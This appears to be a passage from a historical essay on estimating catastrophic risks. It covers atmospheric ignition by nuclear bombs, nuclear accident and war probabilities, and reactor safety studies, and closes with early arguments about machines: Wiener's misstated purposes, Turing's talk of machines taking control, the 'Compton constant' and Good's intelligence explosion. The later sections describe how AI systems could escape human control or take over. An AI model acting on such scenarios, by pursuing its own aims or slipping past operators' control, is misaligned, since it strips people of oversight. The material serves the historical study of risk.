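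Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, and repeats this figure in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Inside Science quotes Buck at length, and Buck's own words support odds of three in a million, or about 1 in 333,000, which is about nine times Horgan's figure.

Compton may never have set such a limit. Ball notes that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 book, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running the chance of ending mankind, which, taken literally, would rule out even a two-in-a-million risk.

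In 1976, after Compton had died, Bethe rejected the odds altogether. He wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1991 he suggested that the story had survived because the idea kept worrying Compton, who had heard Oppenheimer's alarm in 1942 but had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones.

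Bethe was much better placed than Buck to know what the physicists had calculated, and neither LA-602 nor Bethe's 1946 article gives a probability of ignition. He was less well placed to know what risk Compton had privately considered acceptable. His own language had also become firmer since he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Most plausibly, no wartime calculation produced odds near three in a million, whatever Compton may have said about the risk he would have tolerated.

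Calculating a probability would have required some way to count or weigh the cases that ended in disaster. Arago could do this for comets by comparing the size of the Earth with the space a comet might pass through. The physicists had only one atmosphere, not a range of possible ones in which nitrogen sometimes burned, so they had to rely on a theory that might or might not be good enough.

As Buck tells it, though, the decision closely resembles a modern risk assessment. Someone sets the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, experts work out the actual probability, and the project goes ahead because it is lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a limit of three chances in a million of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Compton is not known to have made this calculation.

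Later writers on AI took up Buck's version, and her story is the basis for the "Compton constant", a proposed name for the probability that people lose control of a highly capable AI. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) studies the project to help people developing new technologies, including AI, and treats atmospheric ignition as a "potential existential risk" that scientists had to manage. The episode is a documented precedent for AI risk arguments, although its most famous probability comes from a magazine interview.

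### Measurements, and what ignition would take

By the early 1950s the United States was developing fusion bombs, which could release up to a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bombs. Gregory Breit reviewed the danger of atmospheric ignition in 1952. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the nitrogen and oxygen reactions that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had had to guess at. One of the physicists, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly what the results were for. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. This widened the safety margin, because halving the cross-section halves the energy gained and doubles the safety factor.

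Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear of a chain reaction lasted throughout the testing programme. Spending at Oak Ridge partly supports their claim, although the laboratory was also measuring reactions that bomb designers wanted to use. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT, without igniting the atmosphere.

The public could not read LA-602 until 1973. Wiescher and Langanke say that the government declassified it in 1979, but Ball's date of 1973 is right, because Roger Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, cites the report with the note "declassified February 2, 1973". So for fourteen years after Buck's article came out, readers could find her odds but not the Los Alamos calculation, though they could look up Bethe's 1946 article.

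Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, was responding to Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois. Dudley had revived Buck's figure in the *Bulletin* in November 1975 and warned that a nuclear explosion might burn the atmosphere and the oceans. A government official had asked Livermore to look into the question again.

Batzel's staff simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times the Soviet bomb, and assumed fusion was far easier than it is. They gave nitrogen a cross-section five times the size of the nuclei at high energies, and for other reactions used values 10 to 1,000 times higher than the measured ones. The burning still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. For the sea, they assumed over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium and simulated a 500-megaton explosion, and fusion added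 only 0.006% to its energy. Even a model ocean of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, did not sustain the reaction. Batzel concluded that a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea was "completely impossible".

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also at Livermore, worked out what conditions would let a nuclear detonation spread an unlimited distance through an atmosphere or ocean. They found that the Earth's atmosphere and oceans could not sustain one under any circumstances. They calculated that an ocean that could would need one deuterium atom for every 300 hydrogen atoms, about twenty times the real proportion. Setting it off would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the energy of the Soviet test.

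## Estimating nuclear accidents that had never happened, 1947 to 1979

Physicists could calculate that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they had no similar way to show that one would never go off by accident or that no government would start a nuclear war, because those dangers depended on switches, procedures and how frightened people behaved. The best-known early warnings about accidents and war contained no probabilities.

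### Warnings without odds

In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a clock on its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how it became the Doomsday Clock. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, was married to a scientist from the bomb project and wanted to convey the alarm of her husband's colleagues. The editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union's first atomic test in 1949. They reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs, and went back to seventeen in 1991.

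The minutes on the Doomsday Clock do not measure probability. Langsdorf later said she chose seven because it looked good to her eye. Nobody defined how much danger a minute represented, so a reader cannot tell whether the move from seven to three meant that the danger had doubled. The clock is moved in response to news, which is loosely like revising an estimate on evidence, but no event could show that a setting had been wrong.

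In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Percy Bridgman, who had written to Bethe about igniting the sea, also signed it. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", mostly through the slow effects of radioactive fallout. The signatories cited the best authorities for this danger but did not estimate its probability. They closed by offering readers a choice between a new paradise and the risk of universal death. That choice resembles the religious pattern, although the signatories based their warning on radiation biology and left the outcome to governments.

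### How many accidents to allow

Military planners needed a number because they had to tell engineers how safe a bomb must be. In 1955 a US Army office looked at the natural disasters of the previous fifty years and proposed that accidental nuclear explosions could be allowed to kill Americans at a comparable rate. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* gives the resulting limits as a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb going off by accident and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Hellman says he does not necessarily accept the premise.

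The limit is stricter for the hydrogen bomb because an accident with one would kill more people. If an accident killed a million, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten expected deaths a year. The limit for atomic bombs looks very loose today, since a yearly chance of 1 in 125 adds up to nearly 8% over a decade.

The Army's proposal had three of the five features of probabilistic form: it attached numbers to an unprecedented event, weighed probability against loss, and put bombs on the same scale as hurricanes. But 1 in 100,000 was a target. To check whether the weapons met it, someone had to estimate the actual chance of an accident that had never happened.

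### What a clean record proves

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, took up this problem. Its staff thought highly of their own methods. According to American Heritage, the "RAND way" came to seem the only legitimate way to think about the bomb.

By 1958 the United States had handled nuclear weapons for thirteen years without an accidental nuclear explosion. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958), with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky, asked how reassuring that record was. Part of the worry was sabotage or madness. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* quotes what appears to be Iklé's own recollection that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that one man with access could have set one off. The 1958 study proposed putting locks on the weapons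 and adding more sensors to keep a warhead from exploding unless they detected signs of authorised use.

The probability of an accident is hard to estimate by counting past accidents when there have been none. If crews have carried out 10,000 operations with nuclear weapons, such as loading a bomb onto an aircraft, without causing a nuclear explosion, the observed accident rate is zero. Few people would conclude from this that an accident is impossible.

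Revising beliefs by Bayes's rule gives a different answer, which depends on the prior, the probabilities that the analyst first assigns to the possible accident rates. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every accident rate $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If crews have completed $n$ operations without an accident, the chance that the next $m$ are also free of accidents is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

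After 10,000 operations without an accident, the chance of no accident in the next 10,000 is 10,001 divided by 20,001, or almost exactly one half, so the chance of at least one is also about one half. For the next 100 operations, the chance of an accident is only about 1%. A clean record is therefore good evidence of safety in the near future, but not over a period as long as the record itself.

This example is not RAND's own calculation. *A History of Bayes' Theorem*, a summary of Sharon McGrayne's book *The Theory That Would Not Die*, confirms that RAND used Bayes's rule to assess the likelihood of a nuclear accident. The match therefore extends to the rule and the question, but not to the uniform prior or the figure of 10,000. And the prior makes an enormous difference:

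| Belief before seeing 10,000 safe operations | Chance of an accident in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Every accident rate is equally likely | about 50% |
| Very low and very high rates are more likely (the Jeffreys prior, a common choice among statisticians) | about 29% |
| 90% sure that an accident is impossible, otherwise every rate is equally likely | about 1 in 180,000 |

All three rows are based on the same evidence. A general who trusted the design and a critic who did not could both apply Bayes's rule correctly and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 90,000.

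In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller found in *Accidental War* that members of the public who read the RAND reports fell into two groups. One trusted the military's safety techniques almost to the point of complacency. The other pointed to some 50 known weapons failures, although none had caused a nuclear explosion.

Counting operations also hides how close some of them came to an accidental nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) discusses a film in which Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, describes power coming on in one bomb as it fell. A switch still in its safe position helped prevent an explosion. A simple count would treat this as a safe operation, the same as one in which nothing went wrong.

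Jason Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, confirms that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority, despite numerous accidents and close calls. His title refers to a standard that the United States adopted in 1968, under which a weapon in an accident may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Nobody could confirm from the accident record that a weapon met this standard, because 95% confidence would require about three million accidents without an explosion. Engineers therefore had to estimate the chance from the weapon's parts.

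An accidental explosion would not necessarily start a war, since somebody would still have to decide to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND, argued in December 1960 that the best protection was a force that could survive an attack, because its commanders can wait to find out what has happened. Such a force lowers the chance that an accident leads to war without changing the chance of an accident.

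### Herman Kahn's war deaths

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, estimated the size of the loss. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he set out a range of possible results for the United States and guessed how long the economy would take to recover from each:

| American deaths | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
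| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn argued that these outcomes were all terrible but still different. If shelters could cut deaths from 40 million to 20 million, he thought a government should build them, but people who treated every nuclear war as the end of the world had no reason to prepare for one.

The mathematician James Newman called Kahn's book a moral tract on mass murder. Another objection, in Kahn's own terms, is that preparing for a war might make leaders more willing to risk one. If preparation halved the deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million but doubled the chance of war from 1% to 2%, the expected loss would still be 800,000 deaths. Kahn's table gives losses but not probabilities, so readers cannot tell from it whether the shelters are worth it.

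The table also stops well short of extinction. Even in its last row, where most Americans of the time die, there are survivors and a recovery. Kahn discussed a hypothetical "Doomsday Machine" built to kill everyone, but he used it to test ideas about deterrence.

### From missiles to reactors

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s while studying whether the new Minuteman missile could launch by accident. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with a failure and traces its possible causes, then the causes of those, until reaching parts, such as valves and motors, that fail often enough for someone to have counted the failures. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Bell explained the idea in 1963 using a household water heater as an example. Engineers then applied the method to satellite reactors, to the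 Hanford reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and to civilian power stations. They mostly used it to compare designs, because data were scarce and an unforeseen mishap could make the estimate of the overall probability badly wrong.

Regulators usually judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a chosen set of accidents. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, found this arbitrary. According to the American Nuclear Society, he proposed in 1967 considering a whole range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a limit on a graph that required accidents to be less likely the more radioactive iodine they would release. The US Army had applied the same principle to its bombs twelve years earlier.

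An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. The core of probabilistic risk assessment is using fault trees to find the probability of each failure and event trees to combine those probabilities.

A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt without cooling. In a simplified example with invented figures, a cooling pipe breaks with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The plant has two emergency pumps, and either is enough to prevent a meltdown. The fault tree for each pump has three causes:

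- its motor fails: 6 in 1,000;
- its valve sticks: 3 in 1,000;
- its power supply fails: 1 in 1,000.

Any one of these is enough to stop the pump, so the analyst adds them and gets about 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the path to a meltdown is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

Now suppose that both pumps draw on the same power supply. When it fails, which happens 1 time in 1,000, both pumps stop. Both can also fail separately, through their motors and valves, with a chance of 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total chance of losing both pumps is now about 0.00108 instead of 0.0001, and the yearly chance of a meltdown rises to slightly over 1 in a million. Sharing a power supply has made a meltdown more than ten times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

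In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, which the designers had meant to back one another up. Operators improvised another way to cool the fuel.

### The Rasmussen study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst reactor accident it could imagine. The study estimated 3,400 deaths but gave no reliable figure for how likely they were. The commission later asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities. His team's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in October 1975, used fault trees and event trees to analyse two American reactors and extended the results to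 100.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Across 100 reactors, that comes to 1 in 200 a year, or about 14% over thirty years. The summary for the public gave more prominence to deaths. It gave a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people or more, the same as its figure for meteorites. Together, the two estimates imply that only one core melt in 5,000 would kill that many people. Most of the reassurance therefore came from what the team expected to happen after a melt, including how well the building would hold the radioactivity and which way the wind would blow.

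The meteorite comparison puts different hazards on one scale, as Ord's table of existential risks later did, but it made the estimates look more alike than they were. It counted only early deaths and left out cancers that might appear decades after an accident and could outnumber the early deaths. Unlike meteorites, reactors also depend on maintenance crews and shared cables.

The risk analyst Woody Epstein, in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, considers the study's trees very small for the systems they described and its mathematics approximate, but he thinks they gave plant managers their first sense of safety as something measurable. Later models grew so large that, in his view, nobody can review them properly, and people still treat the final number as the goal. Epstein thinks most of a model's value comes from building it, because that is when analysts discover how a plant can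 fail.

He also objects to multiplying likelihood by consequence, and thinks decision-makers should see both numbers. A 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths have the same expected loss, but a society might reasonably treat them very differently.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, to order a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. His group reported in September 1978. It thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because the data were poor and shared causes of failure were hard to handle. The group criticized the summary most harshly, because it thought the summary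 misrepresented the main report and made the risks look more acceptable than the analysis justified.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported using fault trees and event trees where the data were good enough.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open and let water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The building held in most of the radioactivity, and nobody died at the time.

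American power reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. A single accident could be bad luck, but it should still change the estimate. Suppose someone had thought rates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year equally likely beforehand. One melt in 450 reactor-years is about eight times as probable at the higher rate, so that person should now think the higher rate nearly 90% likely.

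The worldwide record since then also suggests that Rasmussen's rate was too low. Reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima melted too, bringing the total to five reactors in three accidents over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, whereas his rate implies one. The comparison is imperfect because he studied only two American designs, and because the three Fukushima meltdowns shared a cause, a tsunami that flooded most of the reactors' backup power.

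Yet the accident at Three Mile Island made engineers more interested in Rasmussen's method. His team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about, and the accident involved a small leak followed by human error. The team had used its trees to identify the right kind of accident, even though its final probability was probably too low. Researchers have since drawn similar trees for catastrophes caused by AI, but they have no comparable failure records from which to estimate the probabilities.

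### The odds of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, against a country that had none, so people who want to estimate the probability of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers have turned to near misses. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, considered it or might have done so, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that an estimate of the overall risk should in theory help governments decide how much money and political effort to put into reducing it.

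Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, tried to analyze nuclear deterrence as if it were a machine that might fail. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his estimate that a person has at least a 10% chance of dying early because of nuclear war. He became convinced of the danger in the 1980s, while volunteering for a campaign group, and did the calculation about fifteen years later. His alarm therefore did not come from the estimate, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

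Hellman admits that probabilistic risk assessment fits deterrence badly. The method is better suited to parts such as valves, which either work or fail, than to crises, which vary in severity and whose outcomes depend heavily on people. He thinks a crude estimate is still useful. If deterrence has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each year, roughly the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, the risk is tolerable. If the chance is 1% a year, a child born today is more likely than not to see it fail.

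In the most detailed attempt, *What Are the Odds?* (2013), Lundgren put the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%. He considered three ways a war could have started.

The first route is a crisis that leads directly to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at 1%. Lundgren averaged the midpoint of Kennedy's range with Bundy's figure and got 21.3%. He then lowered that figure because no war had happened, and assumed that all the other crises of the Cold War together carried as much risk as the Cuban crisis. The chance of war by this route came to about 13%.

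The second is a false alarm or other mishap that someone mistakes for an attack. Lundgren weighted each kind of mishap by how easily it could mislead people, which gave 100 units of risk between 1945 and 2011. He counted one actual mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors without hard evidence that it was a false alarm. Lundgren began by assuming a 10% chance of a mistake per unit and gave that assumption the weight of only five observations, so one mistake in 100 units lowered the estimate to 1.4%. After estimating how often a mistake would lead to war, he put the chance of war by this route at 44%.

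The third is a conventional war between great powers that turns nuclear. Nine general wars had begun between 1495 and 1945, and Lundgren supposed that a new one would go nuclear 65% of the time. He estimated how far nuclear weapons had deterred such wars and got a 19% chance. The total is the chance that at least one of the three would have happened:

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)(1 - 0.441)(1 - 0.192) \approx 0.61$$

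Lundgren also calculated the expected number of deaths. He assumed that a war would have killed 80% of an average world population of 3.9 billion, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. Multiplying that death toll by 0.609 gives 1.9 billion.

The 61% estimate includes events that could have happened but did not, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. When Lundgren counted only the crises and mishaps that did occur, the chance fell to 44%. He took the absence of war into account in both figures, so that absence alone doesn't refute either of them.

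Lundgren's inputs are easier to attack. The Petrov incident affects his mishap estimate more than any other event. Without it, the chance of war from the mishaps that occurred during the Cold War falls from 35% to 15%. The incident is also hard to classify. Lundgren counts it as a mistake by the Soviet command system, though he admits that one could also say Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. One could even argue that it shows a human safeguard working, much as the more trusting readers of the RAND reports took weapons failures as evidence that safeguards worked.

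Many of the other inputs are Lundgren's own judgements, such as an 80% chance of war if the Soviet Union had mistaken a 1983 NATO exercise for an attack. When he made ten of his assumptions more optimistic together, the estimate fell to 16.4%, and when he made all ten more pessimistic, it rose to 94.7%. He insists that this range doesn't entitle people to believe whatever they like, and that his central figure is the best estimate until the evidence improves. Beard and Bronson cite the 61% but think it is probably too early to say what the odds were, and that nobody may ever know. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark also treats the yearly probability as unknown, though he says the close calls show it isn't zero.

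Other estimates vary even more. A table in *Time to nuclear Armageddon* gives Hellman's range for the yearly risk as 0.02% to 0.5%, and that of Anthony Barrett and colleagues, who studied war through false alarms, as 0.0001% to 7%. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* rejects 7% as a constant rate because it would have made a war about 99% likely within seventy years. The lower end is harder to test, because the period would probably have passed without a war whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in a thousand.

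RAND has since returned to the problem, using fault trees to map how misread signals could lead Russia or the United States to launch nuclear weapons. Engineers first devised fault trees for a nuclear missile. RAND's researchers found that the United States still had no consistent way to assess the risk.

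## Cybernetics and the ultraintelligent machine, 1948 to 1970

While RAND's analysts were estimating the chance of a nuclear accident, several mathematicians who had worked on guns, codes and bombs during the war began to consider how computers might affect the people who built them. Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and John von Neumann all used probability in their work, and Turing's wartime assistant I. J. Good made it his profession. Good was probably the most likely of his generation to calculate the odds that machines would kill everyone.

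### Guns and thermostats

In 1940 Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began working on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, and a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour covers more than a mile and a half in that time, so the gunner had to fire well ahead of it. Wiener treated the flight path as partly random and looked for the formula that predicted the next stretch from the one before with the smallest average squared error. Because the pilot reacted to the shells and the gunner reacted to the pilot, Wiener also began to think of people and machines as parts of one system that keeps correcting itself.

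Engineers call this kind of correction feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and then measures again. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces a new branch of science, cybernetics, to the gun project. Wiener gave the field its name, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* described it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

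Feedback works only if the information arrives in time. A driver who takes a second and a half to react at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres before touching the brake, so even good brakes can't prevent a crash into a wall 40 metres away. Wiener's later warning about machines relies on this weakness of feedback.

### The purpose put into the machine

Many people told Wiener that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that humans can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to show that this was wrong. His example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A program of this kind scores each possible position by adding up features of the board, each with its own weight:

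$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{lead in pieces} + w_2 \times \text{freedom of movement} + \dots$$

Between games, the program reviewed its record and looked for weights that fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He had chosen the features but not the final weights, and he could not foresee the moves those weights would lead to.

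Wiener thought the speed of machines could make them dangerous even if they were no cleverer than people. Humans might understand what a machine had done only long after it had caused harm, so an operator could have a working off switch and not know when to use it. He compared operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their limbs.

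The other danger was a badly stated aim. If engineers programmed a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot stop had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

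Wiener's argument applies only when a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, its actions cannot be undone, and its makers have misstated what they want. He did not estimate how often all three conditions would hold, but he wrote that Butler's catastrophe, the rule of machines over people, was coming nearer as machines improved. He also compared the problem to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought nobody could be completely both.

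### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He objected that Wiener was reading things into the work that the people doing it denied. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. He allowed that a program might one day rewrite its own rules, and even that one machine might design a better one, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed. He thought it logically impossible for a machine that carries out human wishes to develop a will of its own, however elaborate it became.

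Wiener and Samuel disagreed more about what to call the checkers program's behaviour than about the program itself. Samuel had supplied the aim of winning, the features to look at and the method for adjusting the weights, and the program had found the weights. Wiener's warning doesn't depend on whether that counts as originality, because the bottle factory in his example also has no will. It ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Even if Samuel was right that machines only follow instructions, somebody still has to write instructions that match what people want, and notice any mismatch in time.

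Checkers was also unlikely to reveal the problem, because its rules completely define winning and winning is all the player wants. A general wants many things that the scoring of a war game may leave out.

### Genies, golems and the monkey's paw

Wiener illustrated the danger with old stories about magic, pointing out that the magic in them carries out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards he learns that his son has died in the machinery at work and that the factory is sending £200 as a consolation. In another story, a sorcerer's apprentice gets a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop, and nearly drowns.

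Wiener's argument does not depend on the stories, since he made each point separately with a bottle factory, a war game or a car. The stories do make disaster seem more certain than the argument does. Wishes in such tales nearly always go wrong, whereas most factory owners notice when their bottles stop selling. A reader who remembers the monkey's paw but forgets Wiener's conditions will overestimate the danger. Popular writers liked the same images. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opens with the sorcerer's apprentice and the claim that people have feared man-made devices since prehistoric times.

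Wiener turned to religion directly in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). In Jewish legend a golem is a clay servant that a rabbi brings to life. Wiener compared a programmer who plays against his own learning machine to God in contest with the devil, since in both cases a creator plays a real game against his own creature. He also connected power with control, and the judging of human purposes with ethics and the part of religion concerned with how to live. His religious comparisons are therefore mostly about creation and obedience and have little to do with eschatology. His 1960 argument does not depend on them.

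### Turing and von Neumann

In a 1951 BBC broadcast, nine years before Wiener's article, Turing discussed the possibility of machines taking over. He said that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if people kept it in its place by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humans, but thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

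In a talk in Manchester around the same time, Turing argued that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their thinking through contact with one another, and would soon surpass human abilities. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing's "almost certainly" is a judgement of probability about when the event would happen, if it happened at all. He gave no odds of the event itself. He spoke of humiliation and loss of control, but never said that the machines would kill anyone.

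Von Neumann, who had helped design the first atomic bombs and then some of the first computers, published "Can We Survive Technology?" in *Fortune* in 1955. He argued that technology had outgrown the Earth. New inventions had once let countries expand into empty land, but weapons and deliberate changes to the climate now affected the whole planet, and nobody could separate the useful discoveries from the harmful ones. He thought banning research would not work, and could recommend only patience, flexibility and intelligence. He discussed automation as a change in industry and did not warn that machines might surpass their makers.

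Some later writers nevertheless credit von Neumann with predicting that. They cite a tribute that his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Los Alamos mathematician, published in 1958, after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value. As a metaphor, it suggests that nobody can predict what happens after a certain date, but it implies nothing about whether anybody survives.

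Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but he thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, not machines of superhuman intelligence. His reading is more credible because he would have gained by claiming von Neumann as a forerunner. The sentence attributed to von Neumann is Ulam's summary of a private conversation, so even the word "singularity" may not have been von Neumann's.

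### Counting in decibans

Good joined Turing in 1941 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. To read German naval messages, the codebreakers had to judge which guesses about the Enigma cipher machine's settings deserved more work. Turing had them use Bayes's rule to score each clue by how many times likelier it was if the guess was right than if it was wrong. He took logarithms so that people could add the scores instead of multiplying them. The unit was the ban, after Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets for the work, and a tenth of it was a deciban. For a guess $H$ and a clue $E$:

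$$\text{weight of evidence in decibans} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A guess with odds of 1 to 1,000 starts at minus 30 decibans. Suppose the codebreakers then find three independent clues, each ten times as likely if the guess is right as if it is wrong. Each clue adds 10 decibans, so together they bring the guess to even odds. Two more such clues would make the odds 100 to 1 in favour.

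Good also developed a method of Turing's for estimating the chance of something that has not yet turned up. If 500 of the first 10,000 words in a book have appeared only once so far, the chance that the next word is new is about 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The method needs a large sample of similar cases, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of human extinction.

After the war Good defended subjective probability when few statisticians accepted it, and he applied his principles to religion. According to Gizmodo, which draws on the writer James Barrat's account, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability because he wanted to be able to learn from new evidence. Under Bayes's rule, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

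### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good first set out his idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The lecture is mostly about brains and learning machines, but in a passage reproduced in *Irving John Good*, a collection of quotations, he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, setting off an "explosion". He said the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. This is a much better candidate for the first mention of extinction by self-improving machines than Butler's work, which Beard and Bronson credit.

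Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote that it was curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction made the point that followed. With its unstated premises filled in, the argument runs:

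1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design machines far better than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Somebody will set it to work on this, or it will do so unprompted.
5. Its successors will repeat the process, and their improvements will stay large enough and come fast enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

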